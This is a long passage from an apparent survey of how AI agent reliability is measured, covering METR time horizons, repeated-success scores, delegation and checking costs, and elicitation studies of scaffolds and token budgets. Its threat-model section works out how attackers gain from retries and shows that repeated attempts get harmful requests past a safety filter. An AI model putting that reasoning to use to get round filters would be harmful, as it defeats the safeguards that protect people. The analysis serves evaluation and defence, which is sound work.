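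The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's fit. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the average results gave a shape parameter of 0.53. That is close to the 0.6 that persuaded Ord, so the low values for real models can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

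p² = exp(−2Z × (t/λ)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/λ)^k).

Requiring two successes therefore has the same effect as making every task 2^(1/k) times longer. With a constant hazard (k = 1), completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. For an agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.8, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time would be 25 minutes if k = 0.8, 30 minutes if k = 1 and 42 minutes if k = 2.

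The penalty is smallest when the hazard rises, because a second run on the same task then usually gives the same result as the first. A steeply rising hazard makes success on each task fall sharply with length, so the average curve can fall gently only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, with the agent almost always solving some and almost never solving others.

Zhao also proves a version that does not need the Weibull formula. If the average hazard within a task never rises, requiring two successes at least halves the horizon. A smaller reduction is evidence that the hazard rises over at least part of the range.

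Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs from both the old and new suites. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, requiring two successes shortened the horizon by an estimated factor of 1.2 to 1.7. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any version of the main analysis.

Evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Runs that METR started at the same time might share a fault, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from separate batches. The intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the old data, but for only three of the five leading models with enough such pairs in the new data. In a separate analysis of only the new-data tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models' intervals ruled out a constant or falling hazard.

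These conclusions also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. A fault shared by several runs makes their results agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao's check for shared faults would have detected a correlation of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's logistic formula must describe the average curve correctly.
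- A 30-minute task must behave like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR never tested the same task at two lengths, so a "rising hazard" could simply mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest.

Zhao's estimates also differ from METR's in at least one important case. The preprint puts GPT-5.2's 50% horizon at 1,029 minutes, or about 17 hours, whereas METR estimated about 6 hours. Zhao acknowledges using a different procedure. A difference this large is still a reason for caution about the finer results, although the proof does not depend on them.

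Evaluators could settle the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. Until then, it is safest to read METR's horizons as descriptions of results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) likewise treats its 50% and 80% horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles as summaries of one benchmark, rather than as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

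### Different tasks and repeated successes

The 80% horizon also depends on how its definition handles tasks that take the same time but differ in difficulty. One definition uses the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and another uses the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical 30-minute task, 98% on an easier one and 20% on a harder one. If the three kinds are equally common, the average is 66%. The 80% horizon is then 30 minutes by the first definition and shorter by the second.

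Jonas Moss analysed METR's data in February 2026 with a statistical model that gave each task its own difficulty. Zhao reports that the choice between the two definitions changed the 80% horizon in this analysis by about a factor of ten. METR fits its curve to the pooled results of all tasks, so its published figure should be closer to the average version. The average version is more useful to someone who gives an agent varied work, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent will repeat a success on a particular task.

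A preprint by Merlet Echavarría (October 2026) comes closer to measuring repeated success by estimating the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. By Zhao's account, this horizon was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 in METR's old data and 2.39 in the new data, averaged over models. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have a four-success horizon of about 50 minutes.

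Merlet Echavarría calls this a reliability gap. The gap is smaller than it would be if runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, because agents solve many tasks either every time or never. Under those assumptions, an agent would need an 84% success rate in each run to succeed four times in a row half the time. With b = 0.8, that would shorten the horizon eightfold. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the fitted curve.

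The four-success horizon can therefore show a gain in consistency that the 50% and 80% horizons do not show. METR already runs most tasks at least four times, so evaluators could report it without new experiments.

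## Weighting success by what failure costs

The value of a gain in consistency depends on how much a failure costs and whether anyone notices it in time, which none of these horizons measures. There is no standard score of "reliability-weighted success" that takes both into account, and Rabanser and colleagues write that the AI industry lacks a good definition of reliability. The overall reliability score in Princeton's *Methodology* averages consistency, predictability and robustness, so an agent gets the same score whether its failures cost a dollar or a million. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a rule violation by its expected severity, but only within a separate safety score. An evaluator who wants a single number that reflects both cost and detection has to base it on the decision the user faces.

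### When delegation pays

Suppose a task is worth V to the user if the agent succeeds and costs L if the agent fails and nobody notices. The expected value of delegating it is pV − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (V + L).

If a success gains the user V = $100 and a failure loses L = $400, delegating the task breaks even at a success rate of p = 0.8. The user loses $50 per task on average at p = 0.7 and gains $50 at p = 0.9. Each extra percentage point of success is worth $5 per task, but the task is still not worth delegating if p improves only from 0.7 to 0.79.

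*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same expression and subtracts the cost of doing and checking the work. It also separates the worker's gains and losses from the employer's. If a worker bears only $50 of the $400 loss but gets the full benefit, the worker's threshold is 33%. At p = 0.7, the worker would gain $55 on average by delegating a task on which everyone together loses $50 on average.

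The threshold assumes that the alternative is to leave the task undone. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) instead compares an agent with a chat assistant that can also fail. To be the better choice, the agent must have a success rate that exceeds the assistant's by the extra cost of using the agent, in time and inconvenience, divided by the average cost of a failure. If the agent costs $8 more per task to use, its success rate must be two percentage points higher when a failure costs $400, but only 0.2 points higher when a failure costs $4,000.

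The paper's conclusion that a few very expensive failures favour an earlier switch to agents holds only if the agent is slower but more reliable than the assistant. An agent that saves $8 per task can be two percentage points less reliable than the assistant and still break even when failures cost $400, but only 0.2 points less reliable when they cost $4,000. The formula also multiplies the average failure rate by the average failure cost, which underestimates losses if the agent fails most often on the tasks where failure costs the most.

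### When average success is enough

If the user must delegate every task once, and V and L are the same for all of them, the expected value per task is μ(V + L) − L, where μ is the average of p, so only the average matters. An agent with p = 0.7 on every task loses an average of $50 per task, and so does an agent that always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Turning the first agent into the second would raise pass^3 from 34% to 70% without reducing the user's expected loss. If the stakes differ between tasks, the average must weight each task's p by V + L, but greater consistency still has no value of its own.

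Consistency becomes valuable when users can choose what to delegate. With the first agent, the best choice is to delegate nothing, which earns nothing. With the second, a user who knows which tasks it can do delegates only those and earns $70 per task in the pool.

The user gets this gain only if they can predict which tasks the agent will fail. If they correctly recognize a share a of the certain tasks and the same share of the hopeless ones, the expected value per task in the pool is 70a − 120(1 − a). A user who is right 90% of the time earns $51 per task, and one who is right 80% of the time earns $32. Below about 63%, the user loses money by delegating.

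Past runs can help a user choose tasks for an agent, but they can also overstate its success rate on the tasks chosen. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has p = 0.8 on every task, and the user tries each task ten times and labels it reliable if at least nine runs succeed. By luck alone, 37.6% of the tasks get the label, and their success rate in the trial runs is 93%. At the stakes above, the user would expect to earn about $65 per labeled task but would only break even. Using half of the runs to select tasks and the other half to estimate their success rate removes this bias.

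If p is known exactly for each task, a task is worth p(V + L) − L when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The average over the pool is (V + L) times the area under the reliability curve to the right of the delegation threshold. For the uneven agent, the curve has a height of 0.7 between 0.8 and 1, so the average is 500 × 0.7 × 0.2 = $70 per task. An improvement adds nothing to this area if every task it affects stays below the threshold.

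Consistency can also matter when several outputs must all be correct. If a company needs the same kind of reconciliation for three offices, and one error ruins the combined accounts, the uneven agent has a higher pass^3 and is about twice as likely to finish the job. Consistency can also matter when a single failure is intolerable. If clients leave after their first wrong monthly statement, 1.4% (0.7¹²) would stay for a year with the even agent, compared with 70% with the uneven agent.

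However, this advantage exists only when the chain repeats a task or combines tasks that are easy or hard together. If each chain combines three different tasks picked at random from a large pool, both agents complete 34.3% of chains. If a fixed process includes a task the uneven agent always fails, that agent never completes the process, while the even agent sometimes does.

### Paying for retries

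When failures are obvious and harmless, the user can run the agent again. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p runs on average. The even agent, which succeeds 70% of the time on every task, therefore needs about 1.4 runs per task on average, while the uneven agent never completes 30% of the tasks. In this case, the less consistent of two agents with the same average success rate can be more useful.

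A reliability improvement also saves many more retries on long tasks than on short ones. Under a constant hazard, which METR's data neither establish nor rule out, an agent completes a task four half-lives long in one run out of 16 on average. Doubling the half-life makes the task two half-lives long, so a success takes four runs instead of 16. At the same price per run, this cuts the cost of a success to a quarter, while halving the price of a run would only halve it. On a task one-tenth of a half-life long, doubling the half-life would save only 3% of the runs.

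Doubling the horizon saves fewer runs if success falls more slowly with length. On METR's logistic curve with b = 0.8, a task four times the 50% horizon takes 4.0 runs per success, and doubling the horizon reduces that to 2.7. These figures assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. If they aren't, the hardest tasks account for most of the runs. An agent with p = 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.1 on the other half needs 5.6 runs per task on average, while an agent with p = 0.5 on every task needs two.

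Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn the retry calculation into a score. They divide the cost of one attempt by the probability of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. This cost is infinite for a problem the model never solves, so they include a human expert as a fallback and use whichever cost is lower.

Erol and colleagues found that majority voting with three or four answers brought no economic gain on any of six question sets. This follows almost directly from the formula. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so they lower the cost per correct answer only if accuracy more than triples, which is impossible once p exceeds one-third. Erol and colleagues count the cost of computation but not the cost of checking answers or acting on wrong ones.

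Including those costs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one answer to a yes-or-no question costs $1 and has p = 0.9. A majority vote of three independent answers is right 97.2% of the time but raises the cost per correct answer from $1.11 to $3.09. If the user can't check the answer, and V and L are still $100 and $400, voting adds $2 to the computing cost but raises the expected value, before subtracting that cost, by $36, from $50 to $86.

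### Paying for checking

For professional work, checking a model's output usually takes much longer than generating it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, estimated how much time models could save experts on 220 of its tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so without review it was 90 times faster than the expert.

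The researchers then assumed that the expert reviews each draft and redoes the task if the draft is not good enough. Their success rate was the share of drafts that graders preferred to a human's work. The results for these 2025 models show how much review reduces the speed advantage.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
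| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A draft saves time only if its chance of success exceeds the time for drafting and review divided by the time for doing the task by hand. For GPT-5, that threshold is 113.5/404, or 28%. Below the threshold, each retry wastes more time, which is why retries make GPT-4o look even worse. If the expert still reviewed every draft, even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times faster than doing it by hand.

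These estimates rest on strong assumptions. The calculation for repeated tries assumes that every task has the same chance of success, equal to the average win rate. A 39% average could mean 78% on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, where the expert would retry forever. Win rates were also lower on longer tasks, so failures take up more time than the average implies. On the other hand, experts can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and they may learn to write better prompts. Lijo replaces the full redo with a repair time anywhere between zero and that of a full redo, which puts the speed-up from one GPT-5 draft between 1.12 and 3.56.

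The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a failure. Other experts who graded GPT-5's losing deliverables called about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of such mistakes. Trying GPT-5 once saves about 44 minutes per task. If one catastrophic deliverable per hundred tasks got past the reviewer, the saving would disappear if it caused a loss equivalent to more than about 73 hours of work.

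A user who doesn't know how long a failure takes to fix can calculate how long it could take before a tool stops saving time overall. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in the error rate. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be unsuitable for it finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without it. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

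### Reliability and the amount of checking

Users can also change how carefully they check. In Lijo's model, the time to find an error follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. Finding an error leads to a repair that takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Checking pays only while the remaining chance of an error is above

κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is 0.85%. A user who knows the agent's error rate checks each draft until the chance of a remaining error falls to that level. Reducing the agent's error rate from 30% to 3% therefore saves 11.5 minutes of checking per task but leaves the error rate of the final work at 0.85%. The final error rate improves only when the agent's own error rate falls below 0.85% and the user stops checking. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent has reached that level would take 352 drafts in a row without an error.

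If users check either everything or nothing, a reliability improvement can increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose a full check takes 27 minutes and finds every error, and each missed error loses the user 600 minutes. At a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile because skipping it would lose 30 minutes on average. At 4%, skipping it loses only 24 minutes, so the user stops checking. The share of final work with errors then rises from zero to 4%, although the average time lost per task to checking and errors falls from 27 minutes to 24. Huang and colleagues show that in a wide range of such models, users switch suddenly between doing a task themselves, checking an agent's work and trusting it.

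Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs that each contained nine figures, with the costs from the last example in its instructions. In 96% of the reviews where it had the true error rate, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine, and it switched from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. Average checking rose with the error rate, but checking in individual reviews didn't increase gradually, as the exponential model predicts it would.

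In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. Errors remained in 22.5% of the final briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. An agent with an exaggerated reputation for reliability can therefore cause more harm than a less reliable agent that people check. The experiment tested only one model, with explicit costs in its prompt, and provides no direct evidence about human reviewers.

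Greater reliability can also let people check an AI system's work less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models workflows in which AI performs several steps and a person checks only the last output. A longer chain of steps saves checks but is less likely to succeed. Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and the agent redoes any work that fails a check until it passes. If each step succeeds half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes on average, while checking only the last output takes 80. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the averages are 33 minutes for checking every step and 14 for checking only the last output.

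A user who moves from the first arrangement to the second saves 46 minutes, of which only 27 come from fewer retries under the old arrangement. Demirer and colleagues conclude that small improvements may have little effect until they make longer chains worthwhile. In their data, steps performed by AI tend to occur next to each other, which fits the model but doesn't measure the value of a reliability gain. The three-step example assumes that checking the final output finds errors from every earlier step.

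### Failures that can't be undone

Some failures do damage even if the user notices them immediately. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and retries until it succeeds, it fails (1 − p)/p times on average. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of runs per success falls by 22%, from 1.43 to 1.11, but the average number of failures falls by 74%, from 0.43 to 0.11. If every failed run sends money to the wrong account, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs.

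*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agent costs, includes the severity of failures, the expense of recovery and catastrophic rule violations in "risk-adjusted cost". It also cites evidence that failed runs can cost as much as successful ones. If nobody can agree on a price for catastrophe, the evaluator can set limits instead. The survey describes CCPO, a method for finding the cheapest configuration that meets a minimum reliability and a maximum rate of catastrophic failure. Under such limits, an improvement adds nothing if the system still falls just short, but it can make the whole deployment possible if the system now meets them.

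### A general weighting function

Many of these measures assign each task a value w(p) that depends on its success probability p, then average over tasks. Setting w(p) = p gives pass@1, 1 − (1 − p)^k gives pass@k, and p^k gives pass^k. If w(p) is 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it, the average is the share of tasks that meet the threshold. The value of choosing which tasks to delegate is the average of p(V + L) − L, with negative values counted as zero.

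The choice of w determines how large an improvement looks. The table compares two modifications that each raise p by 20 points on one task.

| Measure for that task | p rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | +20 points | +20 points |
| At least one success in five runs | +42 points | +0.2 points |
| Five successes in five runs | +0.2 points | +42 points |
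| Counts as reliable if p is at least 0.8 | no change | now counts |
| Value if the user can choose (V = $100, L = $400) | no change | +$50 |
| Runs saved per success | 6.7 | 0.3 |

For small improvements, the gain on each task is roughly the change in p times the slope of w at p. Results can also become more consistent without changing the average p, if some tasks move towards certain success and others towards certain failure. This raises the score if w curves upwards, like p^k, lowers it if w curves downwards, like pass@k, and leaves it unchanged if w is a straight line. This is why nearly tied models in the study by Faghih and colleagues often swapped ranks, and why a buyer should settle on w before choosing between them.

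Some weightings are also harder to estimate than others. With n runs per task, an evaluator can estimate the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ, which is enough for pass@k and pass^k up to k = n. Measures with a jump or a kink, such as threshold shares and the value of selective delegation, generally need more information. In one of Lijo's examples with ten runs per task, the true share of tasks with p of at least 0.9 was 22.5%, but even infinitely many tasks would only narrow the estimate to between 8% and 41%. An evaluator has to report such a range or assume a shape for the profile.

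Developers also choose how to weight tasks during training. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of RLVR, a task's success rate p improves at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times the task's weight. With equal weights, a task at p = 0.95 improves about one-fifth as fast as a task at p = 0.5. A developer who cares about the last few failures may therefore need to give nearly solved tasks extra weight.

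### Reliability in threat models

The right measure of dangerous capability depends on how much a failed attempt harms the attacker. An attacker who has a copy of the victim's software can test attacks in private and use only the one that works. For that attacker, pass@k with a large k is a reasonable measure, and greater reliability mainly saves time and computing costs.

An attacker who has to work on the live system may not get a second chance. Suppose each failed attempt has probability g of exposing the attacker, who otherwise tries again until successful. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

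p / (p + g(1 − p)).

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker (g) | Eventual success at p = 0.3 | Eventual success at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 raises an attacker's chance of success by 30 percentage points when the first failure ends the attack. An attacker who never risks exposure can keep trying and would eventually succeed at either rate, so the doubling only halves the average number of attempts needed. If AISI's counts of 3 and 6 successes in ten runs of "The Last Ones" reflected the true success rates, the later checkpoint would have increased the danger from attackers who must stay hidden far more than the danger from those who can practise freely.

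Success should be weighted differently for other attacks. For a fraudster who contacts thousands of people once each, the average success rate is what matters. For an intruder who has to get past several similar systems without a single failure, a measure closer to pass^k is more appropriate. And pass@k doesn't apply to an attacker who can't tell a working plan from a faulty one, because someone has to pick out the successful attempt.

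Retries also weaken safeguards. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each harmful request, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting repeated attempts can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model's success rate on any single try. To apply a capability result to a particular threat, an evaluator needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets, who can recognize a success, and what the defender learns from a failure.

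## Studies that improve the setup around a fixed model

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the setup around the model, and a determined attacker may build a better setup than the evaluator did. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budgets or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. An elicitation study keeps the underlying model fixed, improves the setup, and measures how much the success rate rises. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities run these studies to avoid underestimating a model, as UK AISI explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A developer can use the same design to measure how much a single modification raises the success rate.

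### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for such studies. The aim is to estimate the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without first doing all of that work.

The evaluator needs two sets of tasks, a development set for improving the agent and a test set for the final score. Anyone who tunes an agent on the test tasks will find fixes that help only on those tasks, and will overstate the gain.

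The work starts with basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, then gives it a scaffold that at least lets it reason step by step, run commands, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the agent exist, the evaluator uses the best one.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

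| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development tasks |
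| Tradeoff: an easy fix here could do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

The evaluator works on the development tasks until they have dealt with every major type of failure and no spurious failures remain. If new causes of failure keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the five biggest.

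METR suggests that a model's failure is more likely to be spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. An agent that always gives up early fits this description. But METR lists it as a real failure when an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take.

### What happens when an evaluator mislabels a failure

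Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, fails 20 because of a formatting bug, and fails 40 because of faulty reasoning. An evaluator who counts the formatting failures as real reports a 40% success rate, which is too low. One who labels ten of the reasoning failures spurious and counts them as successes adds ten percentage points for tasks the agent may never complete.

The score can be wrong even when the failures are labeled correctly. Counting all 20 bug-ridden runs as successes raises the score to 60%, but if the agent would have solved only half of those tasks with the bug repaired, the correct score is 50%. Rerunning the tasks avoids this error but can introduce another. If an agent has p = 0.5 on every task, there are no bugs, and the evaluator wrongly labels half of the failures spurious and reruns them, the score rises to 62.5%. This happens because the agent gets a second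 try at tasks it failed but never has to repeat a success.

METR's rules deliberately favor higher scores. Evaluators may not lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. They may alter and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier. This makes sense when the concern is overlooking a dangerous ability, but it is a bias for a developer who wants to know how much a change helps.

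The procedure can also hide a reliability gain completely. One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. If the evaluator patches those failures in the old version, a modification that reminds the agent to check its work will appear to add nothing. The difference between the two versions' unpatched scores measures what the reminder adds, while the patched score estimates how much the agent could still improve.

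METR also treats very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, as a warning sign. Ambiguous instructions, crashes, lucky guesses or weak elicitation could cause them. A middling p on a task therefore sometimes results from a fault in the setup that an evaluator can repair.

METR called its guidelines reasoned guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

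### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR measured elicitation gains on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that are now several generations old. It used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, research questions and rough numerical estimates. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and the agents' scores had stopped rising by the time they reached that limit.

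METR first kept the scaffold fixed, using a basic agent that could only run Bash commands and Python code. This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the raw pretrained GPT-4 and 30% with the June 2023 version, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. The gain came from OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Switching METR's most advanced agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a gain of about the same size.

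METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings. With all these changes, success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

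Each score has a 95% margin of error of about six points. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 8.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. A task-by-task comparison might narrow this range. METR also ran 168 of the 195 tasks only once per agent, so we can't tell from the results whether the better scaffold solved new tasks or more consistently solved tasks the weaker one could already solve.

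Some of METR's choices probably inflated the gains. It kept certain task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on some of the tasks, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Other limits had the opposite effect. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service. Tasks closer to real threats may also be less like what OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more room for easy improvements.

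METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once the model's developer has trained it competently for agent work, and easier to lower them by accident. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

By 2026, AI companies had put a lot of work into scaffolds for their own models, and some readers suspected that METR's simpler scaffolds were lowering its time horizon estimates. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

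METR's two default scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more compare the proposals. Only the best proposal goes ahead. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Triframe with Codex, using GPT-5 in both.

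To gauge the uncertainty, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost an even split. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens might have held back the company scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, and Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget. When METR gave Claude Code 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

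The failed runs suggest another explanation, which is that the companies built these scaffolds for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of them in a script that never printed the answers. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, mistaking a solo test for a conversation is a spurious failure. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could make these agents moderately better.

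The result covers two models and one kind of score. METR chose GPT-5 over GPT-5-Codex, although GPT-5-Codex may suit the Codex scaffold better. Two scaffolds with equal time horizons could also differ in how often they repeat a success. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the developer's scaffold did raise pass@1 with GPT-5.4.

Scaffolds made a larger difference in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which ran five models on 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, with three attempts per task. The three scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-actor-rater team, and an agent that wrote a full plan before starting. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points when attempts affected by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6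 points.

The tools differed as well. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points are not purely an effect of how the scaffolds organize the work. Subtracting the lowest of three scores from the highest also gives a positive number unless all three are equal, so some gap would appear even if the scaffolds were equally good. Still, the results contradict Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

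### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on METR's tasks and eight points on a maths test represent different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). This unit is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a modification.

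To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of a modification, an evaluator measures a model's score with and without it. If the model was trained with compute C, the evaluator then estimates C′, the training compute an unmodified model of the same family would need to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues took all their scores from other papers, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each school maths problem and submitted the one that a trained verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from verification was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

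Where the data allowed a point estimate, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In another maths experiment, 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. The compute-equivalent gain is then

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

| Modification | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
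| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times higher |
| Training to use a calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | More than 26 on school maths | 200 times higher |
| Agent that searches a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on programming problems | About 80 times higher |

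For most of the modifications Davidson and colleagues surveyed, matching the improvement through extra training alone would take more than 5 times the original training compute, and for several it would take more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative taken together. They also warn that most of these gains are narrower than those from extra training. For instance, a tool-using model was no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

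The unit leaves out the cost of running the system. A developer who expects billions of queries may prefer a larger model to a verifier that makes every answer 200 times as expensive. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* shows the same trade-off between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. On a test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations needed ten times as many tokens to match models trained with ten times as much compute.

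The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how much the benchmark score rises with training compute. If 200 times more compute had raised the maths score by 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have given a gain of 69. If it had raised the score by only 2 points, the gain would have been 1.6 billion. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting, but doubted that the straight-line assumption held there.

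The measure can't be used when the unmodified model scores near zero because it lacks something that training can't supply. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code, however much compute is used to train it, so no value of C′ exists. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent with another instead.

The measure also shows no improvement when voting makes results more repeatable but leaves pass@1 unchanged, because C′ then equals C and the gain is 1. An evaluator could instead use pass^k for both the modification and the larger models. Suppose ten times more training compute raises pass@1 from 60% to 70% and pass^5 from 20% to 30%, while a modification raises them to 62% and 35%. Under the straight-line assumption, the modification is worth 1.6 times the compute by pass@1 and 32 times by pass^5.

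### How token budgets and harnesses move scores

Current agents can benefit from far more than the 500,000 tokens in METR's 2024 experiment. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

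McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The scaffold replaced old parts of the conversation with summaries, and agents could revise and resubmit their answers. They ran each model on every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without.

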